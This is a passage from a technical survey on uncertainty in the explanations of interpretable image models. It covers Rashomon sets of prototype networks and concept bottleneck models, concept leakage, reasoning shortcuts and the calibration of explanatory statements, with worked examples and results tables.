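Fisher and colleagues applied this to COMPAS, whose formula is secret. They considered a flexible class of models that predict COMPAS scores and calculated the least and the most that the accurate ones could rely on race and sex. COMPAS's reliance falls within this range if at least one of those models relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does. They concluded that race, sex and variables that stand in for them are probably not the dominant factors in the score. This is safer than ProPublica's inference from a single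 linear model, because it allows for other models that imitate COMPAS about as well.

Computing the range is practical for linear models, but Fisher and colleagues call it an open problem for neural networks. Researchers who study prototype networks and concept models therefore explore only part of the Rashomon set.

### Changing the weights of fixed prototypes

Donnelly and colleagues make the problem manageable by varying only the last layer of a ProtoPNet. Their method, Proto-RSet, keeps a trained network's encoder (the "backbone") and prototypes fixed and connects each prototype only to its own class. With 2,000 prototypes and 200 species, this leaves 2,000 weights in that layer instead of 400,000.

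The method then finds the best weights, w*, and approximates the loss around them with a quadratic:

loss(w) ≈ loss(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how steeply the loss rises in each direction. There is no linear term because the slope is zero at the minimum. The good models are those for which the last term is at most ε, and they form an ellipsoid centered on w*.

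Suppose a species has two prototypes with best weights of 0.45 and 0.65. The Hessian has 1 in its diagonal entries and 0.9 in its off-diagonal entries, which are high because the two prototypes respond to mostly the same photographs. The tolerance ε is 0.02. The weights can move √(2ε/λ) from their best values in a direction with curvature λ before the model stops being good. The curvature is 0.1 in the direction that raises one weight and lowers the other equally, and 1.9 in the direction that raises both equally.

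| Change | Distance allowed | Weights at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Trade the second prototype for the first | 0.63 | 0.90 and 0.20 |
| Trade the first prototype for the second | 0.63 | 0.00 and 1.10 |
| Raise both | 0.15 | 0.55 and 0.75 |

The data therefore nearly determine the sum of the weights, but not how that sum is split between the prototypes. One good model gives the first prototype 4.5 times the weight of the second, and another gives the first no weight.

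The ellipsoid also shows whether a user can remove a prototype and keep the loss within the tolerance. With the first prototype's weight set to zero, the loss is lowest when the second weight rises from 0.65 to about 1.06. That loss is 0.019 above the minimum, just within the tolerance. Leaving the second weight at 0.65 would raise the loss by 0.10. Removing the second prototype would raise the loss by at least 0.040, which exceeds the tolerance, so every good model includes it.

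Donnelly and colleagues found a similar adjustment in a real network. Removing one prototype roughly doubled the weight of another, even though the two looked fairly different.

They tested Proto-RSet with six encoders on photographs of birds, cars and dogs. After training, computing the ellipsoid took less than 20 minutes in all 18 cases. They then removed up to 100 random prototypes one at a time, and test accuracy stayed the same or improved slightly. Removing prototypes and fully re-optimizing the other weights also preserved accuracy but took much longer.

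In a user study, Donnelly and colleagues added colored squares to the training photographs of 100 bird species, so that the network learned prototypes of squares. They asked 31 people to remove these prototypes, and the participants removed 80.8 on average. The researchers then compared ways of carrying out the removals:

| Method | Average computing time | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
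| Proto-RSet | 2.1 minutes | −0.5 points |
| ProtoPDebug, which retrains the network | 93.7 minutes | +0.8 points |
| Set the weights to zero and retrain the last layer | 8.4 minutes | −0.6 points |
| Set the weights to zero | almost none | −6.4 points |

ProtoPDebug's results varied widely around their average, with a standard deviation of 10.4 points. Retraining the last layer didn't guarantee that the unwanted prototypes stayed out of the model, because it only penalized their weights.

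In a network that classifies skin lesions, Donnelly and colleagues identified 10 of the 21 prototypes as duplicates or as focused on something other than the lesion. Removing nine of them raised accuracy from 70.4% to 71.0%. Using Proto-RSet, they found that no good model could do without the tenth, and when they removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%. The network needs that prototype given the others it has, but this doesn't show that dermatologists need whatever the prototype responds to. When the existing prototypes are too limiting, the researchers can add candidates from the training images.

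Proto-RSet shows only how much models can differ in the weight they give each similarity score. Every model in the ellipsoid computes the same similarities, so the woodpecker's head would score 6.499 in all of them. The ellipsoid doesn't show whether a retrained encoder would have given it a different score, such as 3.

### Ten concept models trained to differ

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, vary the concept detectors as well. A Rashomon slice is a small group of good models that are as different from one another as possible. They train ten CBMs together to minimize

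(highest label loss of any model) + (highest concept loss of any model) − α × (average difference between models)

The first two terms keep even the worst model accurate. The third rewards the models for producing concept outputs that differ from one another, as measured by cosine similarity, and α sets the weight of this third term.

All ten models share one large, frozen image network. Each model has its own low-rank adapters, which are pairs of small matrices whose product is added to the network's weight matrices. On AwA2, a collection of 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal with 85 labeled attributes, this design required 2.7 million trainable parameters, compared with 217 million for ten separate networks. Memory use fell from 37 to 2.8 gibibytes. However, training took 176 passes through the data instead of 34, and each pass took about the same time.

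A model counted as good if the sum of its label error and concept error was within 0.03 of the reference model's. To measure the variety of reasons, the researchers listed each good model's ten most important concepts by SHAP value and counted how many different concepts appeared on the lists. This is the concept coverage:

| Method | Animals (AwA2) | Birds (CUB) | Skin lesions (HAM10000) |
|---|---|---|---|
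| Rashomon slice | 59 | 63 | 57 |
| Ten random seeds | 43 | 51 | 36 |
| Dropout when predicting | 19 | no good models | no good models |

The dropout method gets all ten of its models from one trained network. Coverage also depends on how many of a method's models are good enough to count, because each one adds a list. On a dataset of celebrity faces with only six concepts, the slice, the seeds and dropout all had a coverage of six.

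#### Why the system predicts "beaver"

Feng, Zhang and colleagues show the five concepts that contribute most to the prediction "beaver" in each of five models. In one model, these concepts include teeth for chewing and small size. In another, they include speed, paws and the absence of tusks. A third relies mainly on the absence of hands, and a fourth on the absence of traits such as flying and stripes. All of these concept predictions are correct for beavers.

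The lists clearly differ, but the paper's account of absent traits doesn't fit its own definitions. The paper says that the absence of stripes supports "beaver" by excluding other animals, but it defines this type of evidence as a positive weight multiplied by a negative concept value, which lowers the beaver score. Absence raises the score only when the weight is also negative, and the paper labels that combination "spurious". The labels for the two types may have been switched.

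Ten models can all predict the concepts correctly and still produce very different outputs, because the penalty depends on the size of the logits as well as their sign. Suppose one model gives "stripes" a logit of 8 and "tail" a logit of 0.5, and another does the reverse. Both predict that the animal has stripes and a tail, yet the cosine similarity of their outputs is only 0.12. Some of the variety in a Rashomon slice may therefore come from how strongly each model signals a concept rather than from which concepts it detects. Feng, Zhang and colleagues checked whether the penalty made the concepts leak extra information about the label, and found slightly less leakage than in models trained without the penalty.

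The differences still affect how the models behave. The researchers chose eight concepts relevant to tigers, including "orange" and "stripes", and reversed the signs of five at a time. Reversing the same five concepts left some models' accuracy on tigers unchanged and reduced others' by as much as 99.5%. Correcting a concept could therefore change one model's prediction and have no effect on another model that is just as accurate.

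#### Using disagreement to decide when to abstain

Agreement among the ten models can also determine whether the system makes a prediction. If too few agree, the system queries an expert about a concept and weights each model in proportion to exp(−loss), where the loss measures how badly the model predicted the expert's answers. The system makes a prediction once the weighted agreement reaches a threshold, and abstains if no questions remain.

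Suppose six models vote for "beaver", four vote for another animal, and the threshold is 80%. An expert confirms a concept that the six had predicted well (a loss of 0.1) and the four had predicted badly (a loss of 1.6). The weighted vote for "beaver" rises from 60% to 87%, so the system predicts "beaver".

Feng, Zhang and colleagues tested this on beavers and on dermatofibroma, a type of skin lesion. The slice gave fewer abstentions, fewer questions and more accurate predictions than either ten random seeds or random samples from a single CBM. This is good evidence that disagreement within the slice helps identify doubtful labels, at least for these two classes. The test doesn't measure whether the models agree on their reasons, because a vote of ten to zero for "beaver" counts as full agreement even if all ten models have different reasons.

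### What seeds and dropout leave out

The coverage results show that ordinary retraining can understate how much the reasons of good models could vary. On AwA2, retraining with ten seeds identified 16 fewer important concepts than the slice did, and dropout identified 40 fewer than the slice.

The kind of randomness also matters. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained groups of 100 networks that differed only in their initial weights, the order of the training data, or the parts that dropout switched off. They compared the most important features of models that predicted the same label.

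On three tabular datasets, changing the data order or the dropout generally produced more good models than changing the initial weights, but the explanations from those models were more alike. A researcher who varied only the data order could find dozens of good models with similar explanations and wrongly conclude that the task allows only one kind of explanation. On two image datasets, the three sources of randomness differed less in their effects.

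Apicella and colleagues stress that their sets contain only the models that their training procedures can reach, which limits their use for finding out which reasons are possible. But most developers never train with a penalty on similarity, so varying the random seed may give a better idea of which other models a developer might have deployed.

### Possible reasons and probable reasons

A search for diverse models shows that certain reasons are possible, but not how probable they are. If eight models in a slice rely on a beaver's teeth and two on its paws, that doesn't mean there is an 80% chance that teeth are the right reason. The penalty made the models differ, and a stronger penalty could have produced a different split. Proto-RSet's samples have the same limitation. It picks a random direction from the best weights and a random distance within the ellipsoid, so how often a weight appears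 in the samples depends on that procedure.

*Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, expresses the difference between predictive uncertainty and multiplicity mathematically. Predictive uncertainty averages over all models, weighted by their posterior probabilities. The review's definition of multiplicity keeps those probabilities for models in the Rashomon set and sets the others to zero. Belonging to the set doesn't determine a model's probability, so the probabilities have to come from somewhere else.

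A Rashomon set can produce a confidence interval, but only with the right tolerance. Suppose the loss is the average negative log-likelihood, the usual training loss for classifiers. Fisher and colleagues explain that a standard 95% interval for one feature of the model, such as a weight, is then the range of that feature across a Rashomon set with tolerance

ε = 3.84 / (2n)

where n is the number of training cases. This tolerance shrinks as the data grow, while the tolerance in Proto-RSet or the Rashomon slice is a number that someone chose. For the first weight in the two-prototype example, and the same Hessian throughout, the two approaches give:

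| Training photographs | Tolerance for a 95% interval | 95% interval | Range with a tolerance of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.02 | 0.45 ± 0.46 | 0.45 ± 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 0.0019 | 0.45 ± 0.14 | 0.45 ± 0.46 |
| 6,000 | 0.00032 | 0.45 ± 0.06 | 0.45 ± 0.46 |

With 6,000 photographs, then, most of the "equally good" weights are well outside the confidence interval. Their relative likelihood, which is a model's likelihood divided by the best model's, also shows this. *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (2025) counts a model as plausible if its relative likelihood exceeds a chosen threshold. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) explains that the set grows to include every possible prediction as the threshold approaches zero, and shrinks to the best fit at one. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) connects the threshold to the statistic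 behind the confidence interval above. That interval corresponds to a threshold of about 0.15, whereas the relative likelihood at the edge of the ellipsoid, with 6,000 photographs and a tolerance of 0.02, is about 10⁻⁵².

That tiny number isn't conclusive, because it depends on the assumptions that the photographs are independent and that the model class contains the true model. When the class doesn't contain the true model, likelihoods can favor one bad model over another with near certainty. Fisher and colleagues also derive an interval that doesn't need a correct likelihood. If a model's loss on any photograph is always within 1 of the reference model's, a 95% guarantee with 6,000 photographs requires a tolerance of about 0.035, roughly 110 times the standard one. They acknowledge that this kind of guarantee gives wide intervals.

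The size of a Rashomon set therefore needs a justification. A tolerance of 0.02 may be right for finding models that a developer could deploy without a noticeable loss in performance, but the data may not support all of those models' reasons equally.

### Whether different reasons amount to uncertainty

Disagreement between the reasons that equally accurate models give can be called uncertainty because the choice among good models is often arbitrary. In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) trained 100 tree-based models to identify which object in a traffic scene caused a car's action. The models' performance differed by less than 2%, but their rankings of 42 features by importance had an average agreement of 0.32, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). For 32 good neural networks, the average was 0.07. The tree-based models agreed more about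 the few most important features than about the rest.

A report on only one of these models would omit the reasons that other good models give for the same answer. Spieker and colleagues therefore recommend asking what reasons a good model could give for a prediction, instead of why one particular model made it. They also suggest using the variance of explanations to measure uncertainty.

The opposing argument, also used to defend faithfulness by design, is that the deployed model is known and other models don't affect how it makes predictions. If another CBM identifies a beaver by its paws, it is no less certain that the deployed CBM used the teeth.

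Knowing the deployed model's own reasons can also be essential for predicting what it will do next. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) studied decision-making policies that relied on different features but behaved identically until the environment changed. An operator of one of these policies needs to know which features it uses, and a list of every feature a good policy might use would not help much.

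As with the lawyer and the birder, which argument applies depends on whether the explanation is about the model or the world. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows this with two ways of calculating SHAP values. Suppose a linear model uses only a bird's crown, but crown and wing have a correlation of 0.9, and both are one standard deviation above average. The "interventional" method breaks the correlation and gives all the credit to the crown. The "observational" method keeps the correlation and gives 55% of the credit to the crown and 45% to the wing, because knowing the wing helps predict the crown.

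Chen, Janizek and colleagues tested the first use with a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. For each applicant, they set up to ten features to their average values, starting with the one the explanation ranked highest. The predicted risk fell much more when they followed the interventional ranking, which credits only features the model uses.

For the second use, the researchers took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them, and fitted a linear model that tends to use only one gene from a correlated group. The observational ranking found more of the 40 genes because it also scored genes that the model had left out as important. This helps a biologist choosing genes for further tests, who wants the genes that affect the response whether or not this model used them.

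For the loan applicant, the existence of equally accurate models that give different reasons is a fact about how the bank chose its model, and it does not make the explanation of the decision uncertain. It still matters if the applicant asks whether an equally good model would have approved the loan. For the biologist, it does make the explanation uncertain, because the fitted model is only evidence about which genes affect the response, and other good models are evidence too.

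Even a complete Rashomon set would not capture all of the biologist's uncertainty. *Position* (2026) points out that the set covers different ways of predicting an outcome from the measured variables, but not the gap between those variables and the mechanisms behind them.

Choosing a model for its reasons can also weaken the evidence those reasons provide. Feng, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a user who distrusts a model for associating deer with jungle could switch to an equally accurate one that relies less on jungle. The new model may well be better, but if zoologists pick the model whose reasons match their beliefs, the match is no evidence that the beliefs are true. Ganesh and colleagues warn that developers could use the same freedom to find a model that passes a regulator's test without serving the test's purpose. Feng, Zhang and colleagues recommend fixing the selection criteria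 in advance or reporting the whole slice alongside the chosen model.

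## Uncertainty about what a concept or prototype means

Comparing different models' explanations makes sense only if each part of a model means what its name suggests. A concept model's score for "gray breast" may be precise and hardly change with retraining, yet respond to something other than gray breasts. Variances and credal intervals don't necessarily reveal this, because they measure only how much the score varies.

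### Concept leakage

Suppose a concept model has to distinguish two equally common species, A and B, neither of which ever has a gray breast. The detector gives "gray breast" a score of 0.2 for every bird of species A and 0 for every bird of species B. The label predictor multiplies the score by 50, subtracts 5 and applies a sigmoid:

| Species | Gray breast? | Score for "gray breast" | Probability of species A |
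|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 0.2 | 0.993 |
| B | No | 0 | 0.007 |

With a cutoff of 0.5, the detector correctly classifies every bird's breast as gray or not gray. But the difference between scores of 0.2 and 0 identifies the species, and the explanation for a bird of species A credits 10 points to a gray breast that the bird doesn't have. If a birder corrects the score to its true value of 0, the model's right prediction becomes wrong. The score carries information that the concept doesn't, which is called concept leakage.

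*CBM-Bench* (2026), a guide to evaluating concept models, measures the leakage of concept i as

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

where ĉᵢ is the predicted score, cᵢ the true concept and y the label. I is mutual information and H is entropy. In the example, the score carries one bit about the species and the true breast color carries none, so the leakage is 1, the highest possible value.

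Good calibration doesn't rule out leakage. Suppose instead that 20% of species A have a gray breast, and that the detector recognizes the species only by its head. Its score of 0.2 is perfectly calibrated, because 20% of the birds with that score have a gray breast. But the score carries one bit about the species, compared with 0.11 bits for the true breast color, so the leakage is 0.89 bits.

Leakage can occur even if the detector never trains on the final labels. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) removed all fours and fives from a set of handwritten digits and trained a detector for the concepts "is 4" and "is 5". Both concepts were false for every image, so they couldn't help predict whether a digit was odd or even. A second network still predicted this from the detector's two scores with 69% accuracy, compared with 50%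 for guessing. A concept's probability depends on how far the image is from the detector's decision boundary, and this distance contains information about the rest of the image.

Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 would fix the gray-breast example, but not the whole problem. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together reveal more about an image than one might expect.

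Models with built-in concept uncertainty can leak more than ordinary concept bottleneck models (CBMs). Based on one training run per model, *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports an average leakage of 0.108 for ProbCBM, which represents concepts as distributions, and 0.052 for an ordinary CBM. Another design scored 0.002, but only because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts. A low leakage score therefore doesn't show that the concepts explain the prediction.

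*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage differently, by retraining a model after shuffling the concept labels among the images. The shuffled labels contain no information about the class, so a model that still predicts the class well must be using leaked information. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage, while a "label-free" CBM leaked strongly.

#### Whether leakage can be harmless

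*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because concept lists are usually incomplete. With only 22 bird concepts, a model that prevents leakage identified 47.6% of species correctly. A model with 500 additional unlabeled units reached 73.3%. Its training also penalized wrong species predictions when all 22 concepts were set to their true values.

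Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the extra information is separate from the part of the model that a person changes when correcting a concept. The leakage in the gray-breast example is not benign by this definition, because the information about the species is in the number that the birder corrects.

Espinosa Zarlenga compared the larger model's five largest weights for each species with those of the model without leakage, to check whether the larger model still used concepts in the usual way. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same, almost as many as the 4.45 shared by two leakage-free models with different random seeds. Without the extra penalty, only 2.01 were the same.

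This is good evidence that the model's most important concepts stayed the same, but it doesn't show how much they contribute to a prediction. If five concepts contribute 2 points each and 500 unlabeled units contribute 0.02 points each, the unlabeled units account for half of the score. An explanation that lists only the five concepts would be correct about them but leave out that half.

### Looking in the wrong place

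A concept detector can also be accurate without using the part of the bird that the concept describes. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence an output. The maps for "leg color" didn't highlight the leg, and those for "wing pattern" highlighted the whole bird. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) found that concept outputs with similar values often had similar maps, even for different parts of the bird. The bird data's species-wide labels probably contribute to this, because a detector can predict all of them by recognizing the species.

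Saliency maps are post-hoc explanations and can be misleading too. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) tests concept detectors more directly by changing the image. It defines a concept's local region as the smallest set of pixels needed to determine whether the concept is present. One test searches for the change outside this region that most affects the concept's score. Another covers the region of an unrelated concept. Neither change should affect the score, but such changes did affect it in many of the concept models tested.

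#### Prototypes and the pixels outside the box

Prototype networks have the same problem, because pixels outside the box around a matching part can affect its similarity score. Each layer of the encoder mixes information from neighboring positions, so a grid cell over the woodpecker's head can also depend on the wing or the background.

Sacha and colleagues measured this dependence on the bird photographs. For each one, they:

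1. found the prototype with the highest similarity and drew a box around the top 10% of its similarity map;
2. changed only the pixels outside the box, searching for small changes that lowered the similarity as much as possible;
3. measured how far the box moved and how much similarity was lost.

In a standard ProtoPNet, the similarity fell by an average of 23.7%. A fall of that size would lower the woodpecker head's score from 6.499 to 4.96 without any change to the pixels in its box. The network's accuracy fell from 76.4% to 68.2%.

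The researchers then tried two remedies. One covers random parts of the training images with gray or noise. The other runs each image through the network a second time with everything outside the box masked, and penalizes any change in the similarity map. The table shows the best combination of remedies for each network. A location change of 0% means the two boxes coincide, and 100% means they don't overlap.

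| Network | Location change, standard | Location change, best remedy | Similarity lost, standard | Similarity lost, best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 8.5% | 23.7% | 1.7% |
| TesNet | 16.0% | 9.0% | 3.4% | 0.1% |
| ProtoTree | 27.7% | 20.7% | 6.5% | 1.7% |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% | 30.0% | 11.2% | 8.4% |

The remedies worked well for ProtoPNet and TesNet but hardly helped ProtoPool. They didn't reduce ProtoPNet's accuracy on unaltered photographs, though the second pass added about 40% to the training time.

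The search looks for the most harmful changes, so the results show how much the surroundings can affect a score but don't measure their usual effect.

Another approach is to limit how much of the image each cell can depend on. With an encoder whose cells depend on smaller areas, ProtoPNet lost only 7.0% of its similarity in Sacha and colleagues' tests. Pixel-grounded prototype networks such as PixPNet build this limit into the architecture and trace each cell back to the exact pixels that can affect it. But a correct box around the head doesn't show whether the prototype responds to the head's color or its shape.

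### Reasoning shortcuts

A detector can also learn one concept under another concept's name. This is a particular risk for neuro-symbolic predictors, in which a neural network detects concepts and fixed logical rules turn them into a label. These predictors usually train on the labels alone, without concept annotations.

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, give the example of a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Suppose its network swaps the two concepts:

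| On the road | Detected by the network | Correct action | Car's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Go | Go |
| Pedestrian only | Red light only | Stop | Stop |
| Red light only | Pedestrian only | Stop | Stop |
| Both | Both | Stop | Stop |

Every action is correct, so training on the actions can't fix the swap. But when the car stops for a pedestrian, its explanation is that there is a red light. The swap becomes dangerous if someone adds a rule that the car may ignore red lights in an emergency when no pedestrian is present. In an emergency, a car with a pedestrian in front of it would then detect only a red light and keep going.

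This is a reasoning shortcut, in which a model reaches the right labels through the wrong concepts. The swap is one of many possible shortcuts. A flexible network could represent each of the three "stop" situations as any of the three, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations, only one of which is correct. If the label were a different number for each of the four situations, there would be no shortcuts.

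Measures of leakage can miss a swap. If pedestrians and red lights are equally common and equally informative about the action, each output carries exactly as much information as the concept it is named after, so the CTL is zero. *CBM-Bench* also measures purity, which is high when each true concept has one output that clearly matches it best. The swapped network would get a perfect score, because purity doesn't depend on whether the matching output has the right name.

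#### BEARS

Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, don't try to remove the shortcuts. Their method, BEARS, aims to make a model uncertain about exactly those concepts that shortcuts affect. It trains several concept detectors one after another, and the t-th detector maximizes

log-likelihood of the labels + γ₁ KL(pₜ ‖ p̄) + γ₂ H(pₜ)

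Here pₜ is the detector's distribution over concepts and p̄ is the average distribution of the detectors so far, including the new one. The KL divergence rewards a detector for differing from this average, and the entropy H rewards it for being less certain. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ weight these rewards.

If one detector identifies pedestrians and red lights correctly and another swaps them, then for a photograph with only a pedestrian, their average gives "pedestrian" and "red light" a probability of 0.5 each, but both detectors lead to "stop". If both detectors recognize green lights correctly, the average remains confident about green lights.

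The researchers tested BEARS on sums of handwritten digits, using pairs chosen so that the labels determine only the meaning of the digit 0. They also tested it on dashcam photographs. The table shows the expected calibration error for concepts when one neuro-symbolic system, DeepProbLog, was combined with different methods:

| Method | Digits, familiar pairs | Digits, new pairs | Dashcam photographs |
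|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog alone | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| With dropout | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| With ProbCBM's concept distributions | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| With a standard deep ensemble | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| With BEARS | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.58 |

BEARS performed best on all three tests. On the digits, it correctly made the model uncertain about every digit except 0. But its error on the dashcam photographs was still very large, at 0.58, so users couldn't assume these concept probabilities were accurate.

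The uncertainty also helped choose which objects people should label. On images of colored shapes, 50 labels chosen with BEARS raised concept accuracy to over 90%, while accuracy leveled off at about 75% when labels were chosen at random or by the original model's uncertainty.

#### Work after BEARS

A single network often can't express this kind of uncertainty because most detectors predict each concept independently. If such a network gives "pedestrian" and "red light" a probability of 0.5 each, it also gives a 25% probability to neither being present, and therefore to "go". According to Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, van Krieken and others proved in 2025 that, under most sets of rules, the independence assumption prevents models from expressing the uncertainty their shortcuts create.

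A 2026 method called NeSyDM avoids the assumption by using a diffusion model. The model starts with all the concepts hidden and fills them in step by step. If it fills in "no pedestrian" first, it can then make "red light" certain. NeSyDM needs only one model, and it matched or improved on BEARS in calibration and in concept accuracy on unfamiliar data.

Developers can also look for shortcuts before training. One program estimates how many shortcuts a set of rules allows, and a 2026 procedure checks whether the rules allow only the intended meanings.

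### When ensembles reveal a wrong meaning

An ensemble can reveal uncertainty about meaning only if its members learn different meanings. If each of five detectors has a 50% chance of swapping pedestrians and red lights, there is only a 6% chance that all five agree. But if something about the data or the architecture makes the swap 95% likely, there is a 77% chance that all five learn it, and the ensemble would then show no uncertainty about the wrong meanings. The standard deep ensemble improves only slightly on DeepProbLog alone, which suggests that training several networks often doesn't produce enough variety.

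BEARS deliberately makes the detectors more varied, but it compares only their outputs on the training images. Suppose one detector determines leg color from the legs and another from the beak, and the two features always occur together in training. The detectors' outputs on those images are identical, so BEARS does not reward the difference.

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez train several concept bottleneck models separately, then combine the concept detector from one with the label predictor from another. They measure how much accuracy falls, rather than averaging the detectors. If the concepts have the same meaning in both models, the parts should be interchangeable.

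They first tried this on synthetic images of colored shapes, with ten concepts and five classes. They varied how much weight training gave to the concept labels:

| Weight on concept labels | Accuracy with own detector | Accuracy with another model's detector | Concepts that match the true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 26.1% | 56.6% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |

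With little weight on the concept labels, each model was nearly perfect on its own, but the other models could make almost no use of its concepts. Accuracy after the swap was close to the 20% expected from guessing among five classes. Comparing the detectors revealed that they had learned different meanings.

To make concepts more reliable, the researchers trained one detector with five label predictors and randomly hid some of the concepts from each predictor. At a weight of 0.1, this made the detectors much more compatible with one another, raising accuracy after a swap from 26.1% to 48.6%. However, the share of correct concepts rose only from 56.6% to 62.3%.

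On the bird photographs, average accuracy was 70.7% with a model's own detector and 70.2% with another model's. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez conclude that concept detection is mostly reliable on this dataset. The result shows that the models share a set of meanings, but these need not be the intended ones. If every detector determined leg color from the shape of the beak, swapping them wouldn't lower accuracy. Checking the detectors against the species-wide labels wouldn't reveal the problem either.

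The detectors can still disagree on individual photographs. For a groove-billed ani, a black bird, five detectors gave "gray legs" probabilities of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99. The mutual information is 0.68 bits out of a possible 1, and the model misidentified the bird as a shiny cowbird. The disagreement is a useful warning about this prediction, but it doesn't show whether any of the five detectors was responding to the legs.

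### Evidence about meaning

Concept labels are the most direct evidence, as long as they distinguish the intended meaning from the alternatives. A single dashcam photograph with the labels "pedestrian" and "no red light" would contradict the swap. But Marconato, Morettin and colleagues warn that ruling out every shortcut may require labels for all combinations of concepts, because a flexible network can learn the labeled combinations and still be wrong about the rest. For birds, labeling each photograph separately would also help. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) recommends marking a concept as present only when it is visible in the image.

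Interventions test whether the label predictor responds correctly when a person sets a concept. They are weaker evidence about what the detector's score means. Espinosa Zarlenga took an ordinary image network and assigned bird concepts to some of its neurons. The network was trained to predict the species after these neurons were set to the true concept values, but not to predict the concepts itself. Correcting the neurons then improved species accuracy. Without correction, though, a neuron gave a bird with its concept a higher value than a bird without it only about 81% of the time, compared with 94% for a CBM trained on concept labels.

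Tests on data that breaks the usual correlations can expose mistakes that ordinary test data hides. In Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues' digit experiment, the models were at least 90% accurate on sums of familiar pairs, although only about 43% of their concepts were correct. On new pairs of the same digits, concept accuracy hardly changed, but the sums were almost always wrong because the mistakes no longer canceled out.

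The equivalent test for birds would use photographs with altered leg colors. If the score for "gray legs" changes with the leg color, the detector is using the legs. If the score stays the same, the detector is probably recognizing the species. Researchers would have to repeat the test for every feature that might stand in for leg color, and they couldn't rule out one that nobody has thought of.

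## What calibrated explanatory uncertainty would require

Photographs with altered leg colors can show whether a detector responds to legs, but not how confident a reader should be in the statement "this bird has gray legs". For that, the stated confidence has to match how often such statements are true. The definition of calibration for labels carries over to explanations:

P(A is true | stated confidence in A is p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

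Here A is a statement in an explanation. Among explanatory statements made with 90% confidence, 90% are true.

Most measures of explanatory uncertainty don't attach a confidence to a specific claim. To get one from a variance of 2.25 in the crown's credit, someone has to turn the variance into a statement such as "the crown contributes between 0 and 3 points, with 90% confidence".

### Four requirements

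Calibration requires statements that are either true or false. "The crown matters" is too vague to check, but "the crown contributes more points than any other concept" is precise enough. A statement's truth condition is what must hold for the statement to be true.

Somebody also has to check whether the statements are true, at least for a sample of cases, and mistakes in these checks distort the measured calibration. Suppose a detector's 95% statements are perfectly calibrated, but annotators record the wrong answer for a random 10% of photographs. Only 86% of the statements will then match the record (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1), and the detector will look overconfident.

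Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) point out in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* that calibration is a property of a group and can't be evaluated for a single case. A claim of calibration therefore needs a reference population, which should be the statements that people read. Suppose a bird model makes 100 statements, each with 90% confidence. Eighty concern absent concepts that its explanations leave out, and 76 of those are true. The other 20 concern concepts that its explanations list, and 14 of those are true. The model is calibrated over all 100 statements, since 90 are true, but only 70% of the statements that people read are true.

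The last requirement is a scoring rule that rewards honest confidence. The Brier score does this. For a statement with confidence p, it is

(p − o)²

where o is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better. If the statement is true with probability q, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p = q. With q = 0.7, a stated confidence of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.21, and a confidence of 1 has an expected score of 0.30. The absolute difference |p − o| would be a bad rule, because it would reward exaggeration: the expected score would be 0.42 for the honest answer and 0.30 for false certainty.

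The Brier score, for which lower is better, also favors informative confidence values. If half of all statements are true, a model can be calibrated by giving each one a confidence of 0.5, for an average score of 0.25. A model is also calibrated if it gives a confidence of 0.9 to a group in which 90% of statements are true and 0.1 to a group in which 10% are true, and its average score is 0.09.

### Which statements allow a test

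| Statement | What would make it true | Is a test possible now? |
|---|---|---|
| "This concept is present" | The photograph shows the concept | Yes, with labels for individual photographs |
| "This concept's importance is between 2 and 4" | The value is in that range under a stated definition of importance | Yes for a particular model or training procedure, but only in simulations for the world |
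| "These are the right concepts" | No other set of candidate concepts predicts better in the population | Only in simulations |
| "This prototype is why" | This depends on the meaning of "why" | Only for a narrower statement |

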